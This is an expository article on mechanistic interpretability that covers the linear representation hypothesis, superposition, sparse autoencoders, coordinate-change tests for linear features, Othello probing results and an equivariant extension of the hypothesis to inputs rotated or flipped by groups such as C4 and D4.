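# Linear feature representations in neural networks under group symmetries

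## Linear features, sparse autoencoders and symmetry groups

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work is based on the idea that a network stores each property it detects in an input, such as a dog's snout in a photograph, as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Inputs often have symmetries. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when rotated by 90°, and a galaxy has no natural upright orientation. Group theory is the branch of mathematics that describes such transformations. We need only a few tools from linear algebra and group theory to ask how the stored directions behave when a group transforms the inputs.

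### Features as directions

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. For an input x, let ψ(x) be the vector that one chosen layer produces, called the layer's activation on x. Interpreting an activation one entry at a time sometimes works, but it often fails because a single entry (a neuron) responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

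The linear representation hypothesis proposes a different unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, and the hypothesis gives each feature its own direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea into the form that most later work uses. In the notation of Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, it reads

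ψ(x) = Σ z_i(x) D_i = z_1(x) D_1 + z_2(x) D_2 + … + z_C(x) D_C

Each vector D_i is the same for every input. The number z_i(x) is zero or positive and measures how strongly feature i is present in x. For any one input, almost all of the C numbers z_i(x) are zero, which is what "sparse" means here. If D_7 stands for a snout and D_12 for grass, a photograph with a clear snout and a little grass might have the activation 0.9 D_7 + 0.2 D_12.

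"Linear" here describes only the step from the strengths z_i(x) to the activation, though researchers also use the word in other senses. The strengths themselves, which the earlier layers compute, can depend on the pixels in a very complicated way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022. It found that many of them assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a method.

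### Superposition

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, but networks seem to represent far more features than that. The proposed explanation, superposition, is that a network stores features in directions that are only nearly orthogonal, which causes some interference between them.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use three colours in a plane as a small example. The directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

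- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

A dark red, with red at strength 1/3 and green and blue at zero, maps to the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each. The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three doesn't move the point, and the two colours can't be distinguished from the point alone. If at most two of the three are ever active together, the salmon pink is excluded, and every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one permitted colour. Sparsity therefore allows two dimensions to represent three features, but it excludes colours that use all three, such as white.

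A second problem arises when reading a feature back out. The simplest readout takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. With red alone at strength 1, the readings are 1 for red and −1/2 for green and for blue. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fully corrects the green and blue readings. With red and green both at strength 1, the activation is (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue. After the ReLU, only red and green remain, but at half their true strength. This kind of error is called interference, and it can raise readings as well as lower them. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) places five features in a plane as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. When two neighbours are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is 1.31.

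Such errors are large in a plane but can be tiny in many dimensions, because the number of directions that overlap by no more than a small fixed amount grows exponentially with the dimension. Levine also cites a classical result that if at most s features out of C are active at once, a suitable random arrangement of directions allows exact recovery of their strengths once the number of dimensions, m, exceeds a constant times s log(C/s). For ten active features out of a million, s log(C/s) is about 115. That result relies on solving an optimisation problem for each input, which a network layer does not do. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove weaker guarantees for a readout that a layer could plausibly carry out, one matrix multiplication followed by a bias and a ReLU. If features are simply on or off and their directions are spread evenly enough, this readout identifies every set of active features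 up to a size of order √m, and almost all sets up to order m/log C.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks learn such arrangements by training a very small network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. In one experiment, the network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, with some interference between them. A version without the ReLU never did this. The experiment shows superposition in a toy model whose features the experimenters chose. The evidence for large networks is less direct, and much of it comes from the method described next.

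### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the directions D_i of a real network in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to estimate them from recorded activations, without labels. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder.

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc with one row per latent, a latent being one entry of the SAE's code. Each row yields one score. There are usually many more latents than the activation has entries. The encoder then applies TopK, a function that keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero:

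z = TopK(W_enc (ψ(x) − b))

The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

ψ̂(x) = W_dec z + b

The columns of W_dec form the SAE's dictionary and are estimates of the feature directions D_i. The k surviving scores are estimates of the feature strengths. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖ψ(x) − ψ̂(x)‖², the squared distance between the true and reconstructed activations, averaged over many inputs.

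In the three-colour example, suppose the dictionary holds the three true directions, the encoder uses the same directions as its rows, k = 2 and b = 0. When red and green are both active at strength 1, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. TopK keeps the first two, and the decoder returns (1/4, √3/4), which is half of the true activation, so the loss is 1/4. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but spoil the reconstruction when only red is active. Training must balance such cases across millions of activations at once, and it can also change the dictionary directions if that lowers the loss.

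Older SAEs used a ReLU in place of TopK and added a penalty λ‖z‖₁, proportional to the sum of the strengths, to the loss. The penalty keeps most latents at zero, but it also shrinks the active ones below their proper values. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued for TopK because it needs no penalty, fixes the number of active latents directly, and reconstructed activations more accurately than the ReLU version at equal sparsity. More recent work such as *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which applies SAEs to reasoning in language models, still uses TopK for the same reasons.

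SAEs can be very large. Bricken and colleagues expanded a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of latents stopped firing altogether when no countermeasures were used, but two countermeasures reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE. That SAE still missed things that GPT-4 uses, since replacing the real activations with its reconstructions made GPT-4's predictions only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

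A low reconstruction loss is also limited evidence that an SAE has found real structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with only one active latent per input (k = 1) could reconstruct every activation perfectly by covering the whole space with directions, and reveal no structure. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that the directions in trained dictionaries often overlap more than they should under a bound derived from the theory that they are nearly orthogonal.

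### Groups acting on images

Four rotations carry a square image onto itself, by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If e is the rotation by 0° and r is an anticlockwise quarter-turn, the four are e, r, r² and r³. Performing one after another always gives one of the four (r³ followed by r² is a rotation by 450°, which equals r), and each can be undone by one of the four. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse. The four rotations form the cyclic group C4. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) introduces C4 as addition on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 modulo 4, where 1 represents the quarter-turn.

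Adding a mirror flip s gives the dihedral group D4. *GC-LIF* (2026) lists its eight elements as the four rotations and the four rotations combined with the flip. The order in which elements of D4 are applied can change the result. For example, if an image has four pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, a counterclockwise quarter-turn followed by a left–right flip puts d, b on top and c, a below. Flipping first and then turning puts a, c on top and b, d below.

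A group action assigns each group element g a transformation of some set, here the set of images, and the result of applying g to an image x is written gx. The identity e must leave every image unchanged, and applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying the combined element gh. Experiments often use C4 and D4 because they only move pixels to new positions on a square grid. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) notes that this makes the action exact, with no interpolation. A 30° rotation would require estimating new pixel values.

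The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. Under C4, most images have an orbit of four. Images with rotational symmetry have smaller orbits. For example, a plain centred rectangle has an orbit of two because it looks the same after a half-turn.

A function f is invariant if its output stays the same when its input moves along an orbit, so that f(gx) = f(x). It is equivariant if g alone determines how the output changes. For the four-pixel image, the total brightness a + b + c + d is invariant under C4. Let p be the right column minus the left, and q the top row minus the bottom. The pair (p, q) is equivariant because a quarter-turn of any image changes it to (−q, p), which is a quarter-turn of the pair. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* gives image classification as an invariant task, because the label "dog" should stay the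 same when the image rotates, and segmentation as an equivariant one, because the dog's outline should rotate with the dog. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output does not change, as *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) also points out.

Multiplying by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) changes (p, q) to (−q, p). *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) uses the same matrix, here written ρ(r), to turn pixel coordinates by 90°. Its square, ρ(r²), reverses both signs, and its fourth power is the identity matrix, because four quarter-turns make a full turn. A matrix representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to every element g, such that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). One group has many representations. C4 also acts on the list of pixels (a, b, c, d) through 4 × 4 matrices that reorder the entries, and on the total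 brightness through the number 1. Equivariance can then take the form f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x).

The word "representation" is ambiguous here. In machine learning it means a network's internal encoding of an input, and in algebra it means the assignment ρ. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) uses both senses in one sentence and adds "in the algebraic sense" to the second. "Linear representation" is also ambiguous, since it is a standard algebraic term for ρ but is unrelated to groups in the linear representation hypothesis. The full name "matrix representation of a group" avoids the confusion, and so does "activation" for the vector that a layer produces.

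### The same dog in four orientations

Let x be a photograph of a dog with a ball in its mouth, and let rx be the same photograph after a quarter-turn. In an ordinary network, the activations ψ(x) and ψ(rx) usually differ, even though both photographs show the same dog, breed and ball. If the activations were invariant to the rotation, ψ(rx) would equal ψ(x), and the same sum of feature directions would describe both.

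The basic hypothesis cannot express this. Each D_i is fixed, so when the activation changes, the strengths z_i(x) have to change, and the upright dog and the sideways dog become different features. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that, to stay faithful to the network, an SAE would need separate directions for what a person would call one feature. A thousand such features could take up 4,000 directions under C4 and 8,000 under D4.

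Sometimes the network itself has separate directions. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article on image classifiers, reports that these networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then merge the two. Before the merge, an SAE that lists two dog directions describes the network correctly, but it lists them as unrelated entries among thousands. The reconstruction loss compares one activation at a time with its reconstruction, so nothing in training links the two latents or records that a mirror flip turns one into the other.

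## What it means to say that a feature is linear

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for the claim that ψ(x) is a weighted sum, Σ z_i(x) D_i, and for several other claims. A network can satisfy one of these claims but not another. Changes in activations also affect the claims differently, so any account of how rotating a photograph affects linear features depends on which claim it starts from.

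### Four claims under one name

One claim is that changing a feature moves the activation by a constant vector v. If v represents the change from male to female, a language model's vector for "queen" minus its vector for "king" should roughly equal "woman" minus "man", and other male–female pairs should give the same difference. The pattern does not hold consistently. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies of this kind and less than 30% on a larger one. Researchers use the same idea in steering, where they add v to an activation to change what the model writes.

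Calling a feature linear can also mean that a linear probe can read it. A linear probe computes a score w·ψ(x) + b, with weights w and an offset b learned from examples. If the score reliably separates French text from English, the language of the text is linearly readable at that layer, whatever the rest of the activation represents.

The weighted sum is more ambitious, because it covers the whole activation, including properties that nobody has thought to probe for.

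The fourth claim is that all of a language model's information about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, lies in one linear subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) works with this hypothesis. A probe can succeed even if the claim is false, because other traces of the concept may remain elsewhere in the activation. If the claim is true, deleting the subspace removes all of the model's information about the concept. In the paper's experiments, deletion removed most of the information about singular and plural.

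### Storing a feature and reading it

A network that stores features as a weighted sum may not be able to read them with linear probes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats storage and access as separate claims and shows that linear access requires more neurons.

In an example from Garg and colleagues, the feature "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 0.5 and happy at strength 2 then has the activation (2.5, 2). Taking the dot product with the cat direction gives 2.5 instead of 0.5, because the two directions overlap. The probe (1, −1) gives the correct 0.5 for cat, and the probe (0, 1) gives the correct 2 for happy, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues prove that the main requirement in general is for a feature's direction to be nearly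 orthogonal to the other features' probes, though it can overlap heavily with their directions.

They also work out how many dimensions linear access needs when at most s features out of C are active at once. The previous section gave a figure of order s log(C/s), which assumed a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input. Linear probes need at least order (s²/log s) log(C/s) dimensions, and order s² log C is enough. For ten active features out of a million, the number of dimensions rises from about 115 to as much as 1,400, leaving out constants that depend on the permitted error. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed with the optimising decoder and quadruples those needed with linear probes. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the probe doesn't help much. Superposition is still possible, since the number of features can grow exponentially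 with the dimension, but a single layer can read fewer simultaneous features than the activation can hold.

### Displacement, probe and steering vector

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis for concepts with two values, such as male and female. In the subspace version, the differences between all matched pairs lie along one line. In the measurement version, a linear probe predicts the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing unrelated concepts.

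The different senses in which a feature can be linear are provably connected at the last layer of a language model. There, the model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the γ differences between male and female words all point in the same direction, that direction works as a probe for gender on λ.

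In general, the steering vector isn't parallel to the gender direction. To raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting the choice between "king" and its French equivalent "roi", it has to have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the English–French direction.

Park and colleagues change the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, so that the probe and the steering vector coincide. Their "causal inner product" makes concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, orthogonal. They estimate it from the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors, though they acknowledge that their theory allows other choices.

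Training doesn't determine the angles between word vectors. If A is any invertible matrix, we can replace every word vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) and every λ by A^(−T)λ, where A^(−T) is the transposed inverse of A. Every dot product λ·γ(y) stays the same, and so does every prediction, but the angles between word vectors can change.

Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. The reason for this is an open problem. The method also needs matched pairs, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious opposite.

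### Linear need not mean one-dimensional

A paper by Elhage and colleagues defined a linear representation as one in which features correspond to directions. Chris Olah, who worked on that paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had mixed up the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behaviour means that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense when its vector gets longer.

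A feature can behave linearly even if it is two-dimensional. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, so that each day has its own ray from the centre. Moving outwards along the ray for Tuesday makes "Tuesday" stronger, and moving around the circle changes the day. Training a probe for Tuesday still yields a direction, and steering towards Tuesday still means adding a vector. Olah concludes that the evidence from probes and steering supports linear behaviour but does not show that features are one-dimensional.

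Olah considers linear behaviour more important than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but if features did not add and scale linearly, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. Olah presented these definitions as provisional.

### Changes of coordinates

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim that a feature is linear is incomplete until we specify the changes of coordinates under which it holds. Two networks can compute the same function even if one's activations are stretched or rotated versions of the other's, so a claim about the function should hold for both.

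The changes of coordinates form groups, but these groups act on activations. The rotations of photographs in the previous section act on inputs. Yao and colleagues compare three groups, each containing the next:

| Group | Change to an activation h | What it preserves, besides what the row above lists |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Ah + t, with any invertible matrix A | straight lines, dimensions of subspaces, equality of displacements |
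| Similarity | sQh + t, with a rotation or reflection Q and a scale s > 0 | angles and cosines |
| Isometry | Qh + t | lengths and distances |

Under an affine change x → Ax + t, a displacement v becomes Av because the shift t cancels out in a difference. To keep a probe's readout the same, its weights w must become A^(−T)w and its offset must change to cancel the effect of t.

Suppose A doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and the displacement and the probe weights are both (1, 1). Their dot product is 2, so adding the displacement raises the probe's score by 2. In the new coordinates, the displacement is (2, 1) and the probe is (0.5, 1). The dot product is still 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, but the cosine between the two vectors has fallen from 1 to 0.8, so they point the same way only in the original coordinates.

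The difference matters if someone uses the probe's weights as a steering vector. Adding (0.5, 1) in the new coordinates amounts to adding (0.25, 1) in the old ones, so the same procedure has a different effect on an equivalent network. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into displacements gives consistent results under every invertible change of coordinates, except the useless rule that converts every probe to zero. Probes and displacements change in the same way under isometries, but under similarities only their directions do.

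Similar slips can happen within one study. Yao and colleagues give the example of work by Arditi and colleagues on how language models refuse requests. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues added a vector to the activations, where the vector's length matters. In another, they removed the activations' component along that vector, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, and they presented the results as evidence for a single "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues dispute the assumption that both results concern the same mathematical object, but not the results themselves.

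Under one proposal, a complete claim that a feature is linear should specify four things: the group of coordinate changes, the kind of object (a displacement, a probe, a subspace), the procedure that finds it, and the statement about it. The procedure has to be equivariant, so that changing the coordinates changes its output in the matching way, and the truth of the statement has to be invariant. The procedure must be specified separately from the object because two methods can return the same kind of object under different assumptions. For example, principal component analysis needs a notion of angle or length to find the direction of greatest variance, whereas subtracting the mean activations of two groups of inputs does not.

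### Why query and key vectors have no fixed angles

Sometimes the network's architecture determines the changes of coordinates under which a claim must remain true. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information passes between them. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by Λ^(−T) leaves every dot product unchanged.

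Suppose an attention head has the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with each. If we double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key, the query becomes (2, 0) and the keys become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Both dot products are still 1, but the angle between the keys is now about 127°. The head still computes the same function, so the original right angle was a property only of that particular choice of weights.

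Many models also use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of coordinates by an amount that depends on a token's position. This leaves fewer permissible matrices Λ, but those matrices can still stretch different pairs by different amounts, so angles remain arbitrary.

Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. With this method, two networks that compute the same function could discard different tokens. To avoid this, they suggest comparing two keys by the squared change in the attention score when one replaces the other, averaged over the queries that actually occur. Their argument doesn't rule out using angles in the residual stream, the running sum to which each transformer layer adds its output, because changing Λ doesn't affect the activations there.

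### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

The same test separates an SAE's assumption that activations are weighted sums of dictionary vectors from the assumption built into its reconstruction loss. If we multiply all activations by an invertible matrix A, we can multiply the dictionary by A and the encoder by its inverse, and each reconstruction is still a weighted sum with the same latents. The reconstruction loss, however, generally changes. With the stretch from the earlier example, the errors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each add 1 to the loss before the change, but 4 and 1 after it. Training on the stretched activations therefore puts more weight on accuracy along the first coordinate and may produce a different dictionary. Only isometries preserve the loss for every possible error.

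The sparsity penalty restricts the space of latents, not the space of activations. Mixing the latents with an invertible matrix and undoing the mixture in the dictionary leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but it usually changes the penalty. For example, rotating the code (1, 0) by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has two active latents instead of one and raises the sum of strengths from 1 to 1.41. The only mixtures that leave the penalty unchanged for every code are those that reorder latents or flip their signs. Making an SAE sparser therefore doesn't justify measuring its errors by ordinary distance.

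### Objections to the coordinate test

Any claim passes the test if the group is small enough, so Yao and colleagues accept that passing alone means little. They measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it holds. Researchers also cannot simply assume that the group contains only isometries everywhere, because query and key vectors allow changes that are not isometries.

Another objection is that a trained network has one particular set of weights, so its angles are real facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this too, but reply that these facts describe only a single training run until someone shows that they recur across runs and random seeds. That seems right for general claims about networks, though someone monitoring one deployed model may not need a general claim.

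A third objection is that the proposal only relabels assumptions that careful researchers already state, as Park and colleagues did with their inner product. The reply is that stating the inner product makes disagreements about it more precise. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere. In high dimensions even random vectors are nearly orthogonal, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can strengthen the effect. The question is then which inner product, if any, makes orthogonality informative.

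### The Othello result

Some of the best-known evidence for linear features comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs and flipping the ones they capture. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without any description of the board. Non-linear probes recovered the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

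In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried different labels on the same network. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were right 62–75% of the time, depending on the layer. Always guessing the most likely state of each square scored 61.8%. Probes that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player about to move, reached 99% accuracy by layer 4. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures.

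The labels make such a difference because the players alternate. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers has the same sign as their product in all four cases, so colour can be fully recoverable from the activation without being linear in it.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe reads. Lee and colleagues treat the formation of a linear feature and its use as separate claims. Nanda and colleagues tested use by adding the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer, to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own. They then compared the network's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier, more complicated method.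 But late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board, so these features don't explain all of its play.

### Why examples cannot settle the general claim

Lee and colleagues list many other linear features in language models, including the latitude and longitude of places, the sentiment of film reviews and political leaning. Linearity also seems to depend on the training data. In one study they cite, relations whose members often appear together in the data, such as country to capital, were linear, while those whose members appear together less often, such as company to CEO, were not.

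What such examples show about the hypothesis depends on its scope. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false. In a later comment on the essay, Smith regretted not having been more confident that the strong version was wrong.

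More examples of linear features would not establish the strong claim that all features are directions. Researchers find these examples with linear tools, so they are not a random sample of what a network computes, and Smith warns against treating them as typical. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim, and researchers have proposed several.

The weak version has the opposite problem, according to Lee and colleagues, because no counterexample can refute it. Its defenders can always reply that the feature wasn't one of the "some". Evidence also doesn't carry over easily from one case to the next. For example, one study of gender may test whether "king" can become "queen", while another tests what a model assumes about nurses. New models also keep replacing the ones researchers have tested. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez,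 Wu and colleagues (2026) call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings rather than a universal law.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general question with specific ones. A claim would name the model, the layer, the feature, the dataset and the permitted error, and say whether it concerns formation or use. The Othello result fits this form. At layer 4 of that network, on 1,000 games held back from training, linear probes classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with 99% accuracy. Yao and colleagues' test also considers changes of coordinates. Nanda and colleagues' probes had no offset, so the claim that such probes exist remains true under any invertible matrix A but not necessarily under a shift t. If the probes had an offset, the claim would remain true under both.

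## Extending the hypothesis to inputs that a group transforms

Erdogan and Lucic extend the linear representation hypothesis so that the upright dog and the sideways dog can share their features. If a group G acts on the inputs and g is any element of G, their version reads

ψ(gx) = ρ(g)ψ(x) = Σ z_i(x) ρ(g)D_i

Here ρ(g) is a square matrix that depends on g but not on the image x. When the image turns, the strengths z_i(x) stay the same and each direction D_i moves to ρ(g)D_i. For example, if the upright photograph has the activation 0.9 D_7 + 0.2 D_12, for a clear snout and a little grass, then after a quarter-turn r it has the activation 0.9 ρ(r)D_7 + 0.2 ρ(r)D_12.

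Storing a matrix for the quarter-turn can take much less space than storing every rotated direction separately. In a layer with 256 numbers, a thousand features under C4 would need 3,000 extra directions, or 768,000 numbers. A single 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 numbers, and applying it repeatedly to the original directions produces all the extra ones.

If every version of an image had the same strengths on the same directions, the network would be invariant. We therefore choose one canonical input x₀ from each orbit and use the directions D_i for it alone. Any other member of the orbit, gx₀, has the same strengths as x₀, but on the directions ρ(g)D_i. Each ρ(g)D_i represents the feature of D_i transformed by g. For example, if D_20 represents "ball to the left of the dog", then ρ(r)D_20 represents "ball below the dog", because r is an anticlockwise turn.

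### When one activation determines the other

Even a complicated map from ψ(x) to ψ(rx) can exist only if two images with equal activations still have equal activations after both are rotated. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* uses two styles of the letter A to show how this can fail. A layer might send both upright letters to the same point but the rotated letters to different points. No function could then map the shared point to both results.

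The four-pixel image from earlier shows when this happens. A quarter-turn changes its right-minus-left difference p and top-minus-bottom difference q from (p, q) to (−q, p). Suppose an encoder keeps only p. After the turn it outputs −q, which can't be computed from p, so no map exists for the quarter-turn. A map does exist for the half-turn, which changes p to −p. An encoder that keeps only the total brightness has a map for every rotation, because rotating the image doesn't change the total.

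Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, proves more generally that discarding information in a linear encoder doesn't prevent a linear operator from reproducing the transformation unless the transformation moves some of that information back into the part the encoder kept. In Sun's measurements on trained weights, the amount moved back had a correlation of −0.97 with how well a linear operator could reproduce the transformation, while the number of dimensions kept had a correlation of only 0.50. Sun also distinguishes this ability from task performance. The encoder that keeps only p allows perfect accuracy on every task about p, but a linear operator on its output can't reproduce a quarter-turn.

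The map exists whenever ψ is invertible. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) constructs it by recovering the image from the activation, rotating the image, and running the network again. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) points out that the activations don't have to fill the whole space, because only points that come from real inputs matter. It also notes that the map can fail under occlusion. If a mug's handle is hidden behind it, the photograph may look just like one of a mug without a handle, but turning the mugs would reveal the difference. Image rotations are an easier case than rotations of objects in space, because two photographs that look the same still look the same after both are rotated.

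### Why the map should be linear

Invertibility guarantees very little about the form of the map, which could be as complicated as the network itself. Erdogan and Lucic assume that the map is a matrix because many transformations of interest, such as rotations, are linear. These transformations are linear on pixels. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) gives the example of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, on which C4 acts through 784 × 784 matrices. But the network between the pixels and the activation isn't linear, so a transformation that is linear on pixels need not be linear on activations.

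If the activation in the four-pixel example is changed to (p, q³), it still determines p and q, so a map for the quarter-turn exists, but that map is not linear. The turn changes the activation of an image with (p, q) = (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and that of an image with (p, q) = (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The only matrix that fits both images sends any (a, b) to (−b, a). An image with p = q = 2 has the activation (2, 8), which that matrix sends to (−8, 2), but the true activation after the turn is (−2, 8).

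There are better reasons to hope for a linear map. Lenc and Vedaldi note that the next step after an image encoding is often a linear classifier or a linear filter, which can use information only if it is in a simple form. Some hand-designed encodings also transform linearly by construction. Their example is HOG, an older method that divides an image into cells and counts the edges at each orientation in each cell. A mirror flip swaps cells and swaps orientations within them, so it only reorders the entries, which a matrix can do. A quarter-turn does this only approximately, because most versions of HOG sort edges into nine orientation bins and 90° isn't a whole number of bins. Tonnaer, in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement (LSBD)*, adds the practical reason that a single matrix is a short and complete description of what a transformation does.

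None of this shows that a trained network will satisfy the hypothesis. Erdogan and Lucic formally state the hypothesis as an equality, but in the text they assume only that linear maps explain the changes "to a large degree".

### One matrix for every image

The matrix must also be the same for every image, since otherwise the hypothesis would be almost trivial. For any one image with a non-zero activation, some matrix takes ψ(x) to ψ(rx). A single matrix can also do this for a whole set of images if their activations are linearly independent. In a layer with 256 numbers, we could fit 256 such images perfectly and learn nothing about the network. Lenc and Vedaldi require one map for all images because the map captures a geometric property of the encoding only under that condition.

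The condition can fail even when the changes look regular. Sun studied how activations change as an object's colour moves around the colour wheel, and tried to predict the new activation from starting colours left out of the fit. This worked with a map that depended on the starting colour, but not with a single family of linear maps for all starting colours.

If each group element g has one matrix ρ(g) that works for every image, then turning an image x by h and then by g gives ψ(ghx) = ρ(g)ψ(hx) = ρ(g)ρ(h)ψ(x). The hypothesis also gives ψ(ghx) = ρ(gh)ψ(x). If the activations span the space, ρ(gh) must equal ρ(g)ρ(h), so ρ is a matrix representation of the group. In particular, ρ(r)⁴ must be the identity matrix.

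### What the fixed strengths add

The invariance of the strengths follows from the rest of the hypothesis. Multiplying a weighted sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term, so ρ(g) Σ z_i(x₀) D_i = Σ z_i(x₀) ρ(g)D_i. Once a linear map exists, any sparse description of the canonical activation also gives one for each rotated activation, with the same strengths and with each direction D_i replaced by ρ(g)D_i. The hypothesis therefore assumes only that the linear map exists and that the original claim holds, namely that the canonical activation is a sparse sum of meaningful directions.

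Superposition works because feature directions are nearly orthogonal, but ρ(g) need not preserve angles. For example, ρ(r) can be the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (1/2, 0), since its fourth power is the identity. This matrix moves the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (−2, 1/2) and (2, 1/2), which are about 152° apart. In that network, two features that are easy to read separately in the upright image would interfere strongly in the sideways one, even though their strengths had not changed.

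### Why a single line cannot record four orientations

The rule for combining matrices limits which features are possible. Suppose a feature occupies a line in activation space, and every rotation maps that line to itself. A quarter-turn then multiplies every point on the line by some real number λ. Four quarter-turns bring the image back to where it started, so λ⁴ = 1, and λ must be 1 or −1. The same argument works for any finite group, because repeating any element often enough gives the identity.

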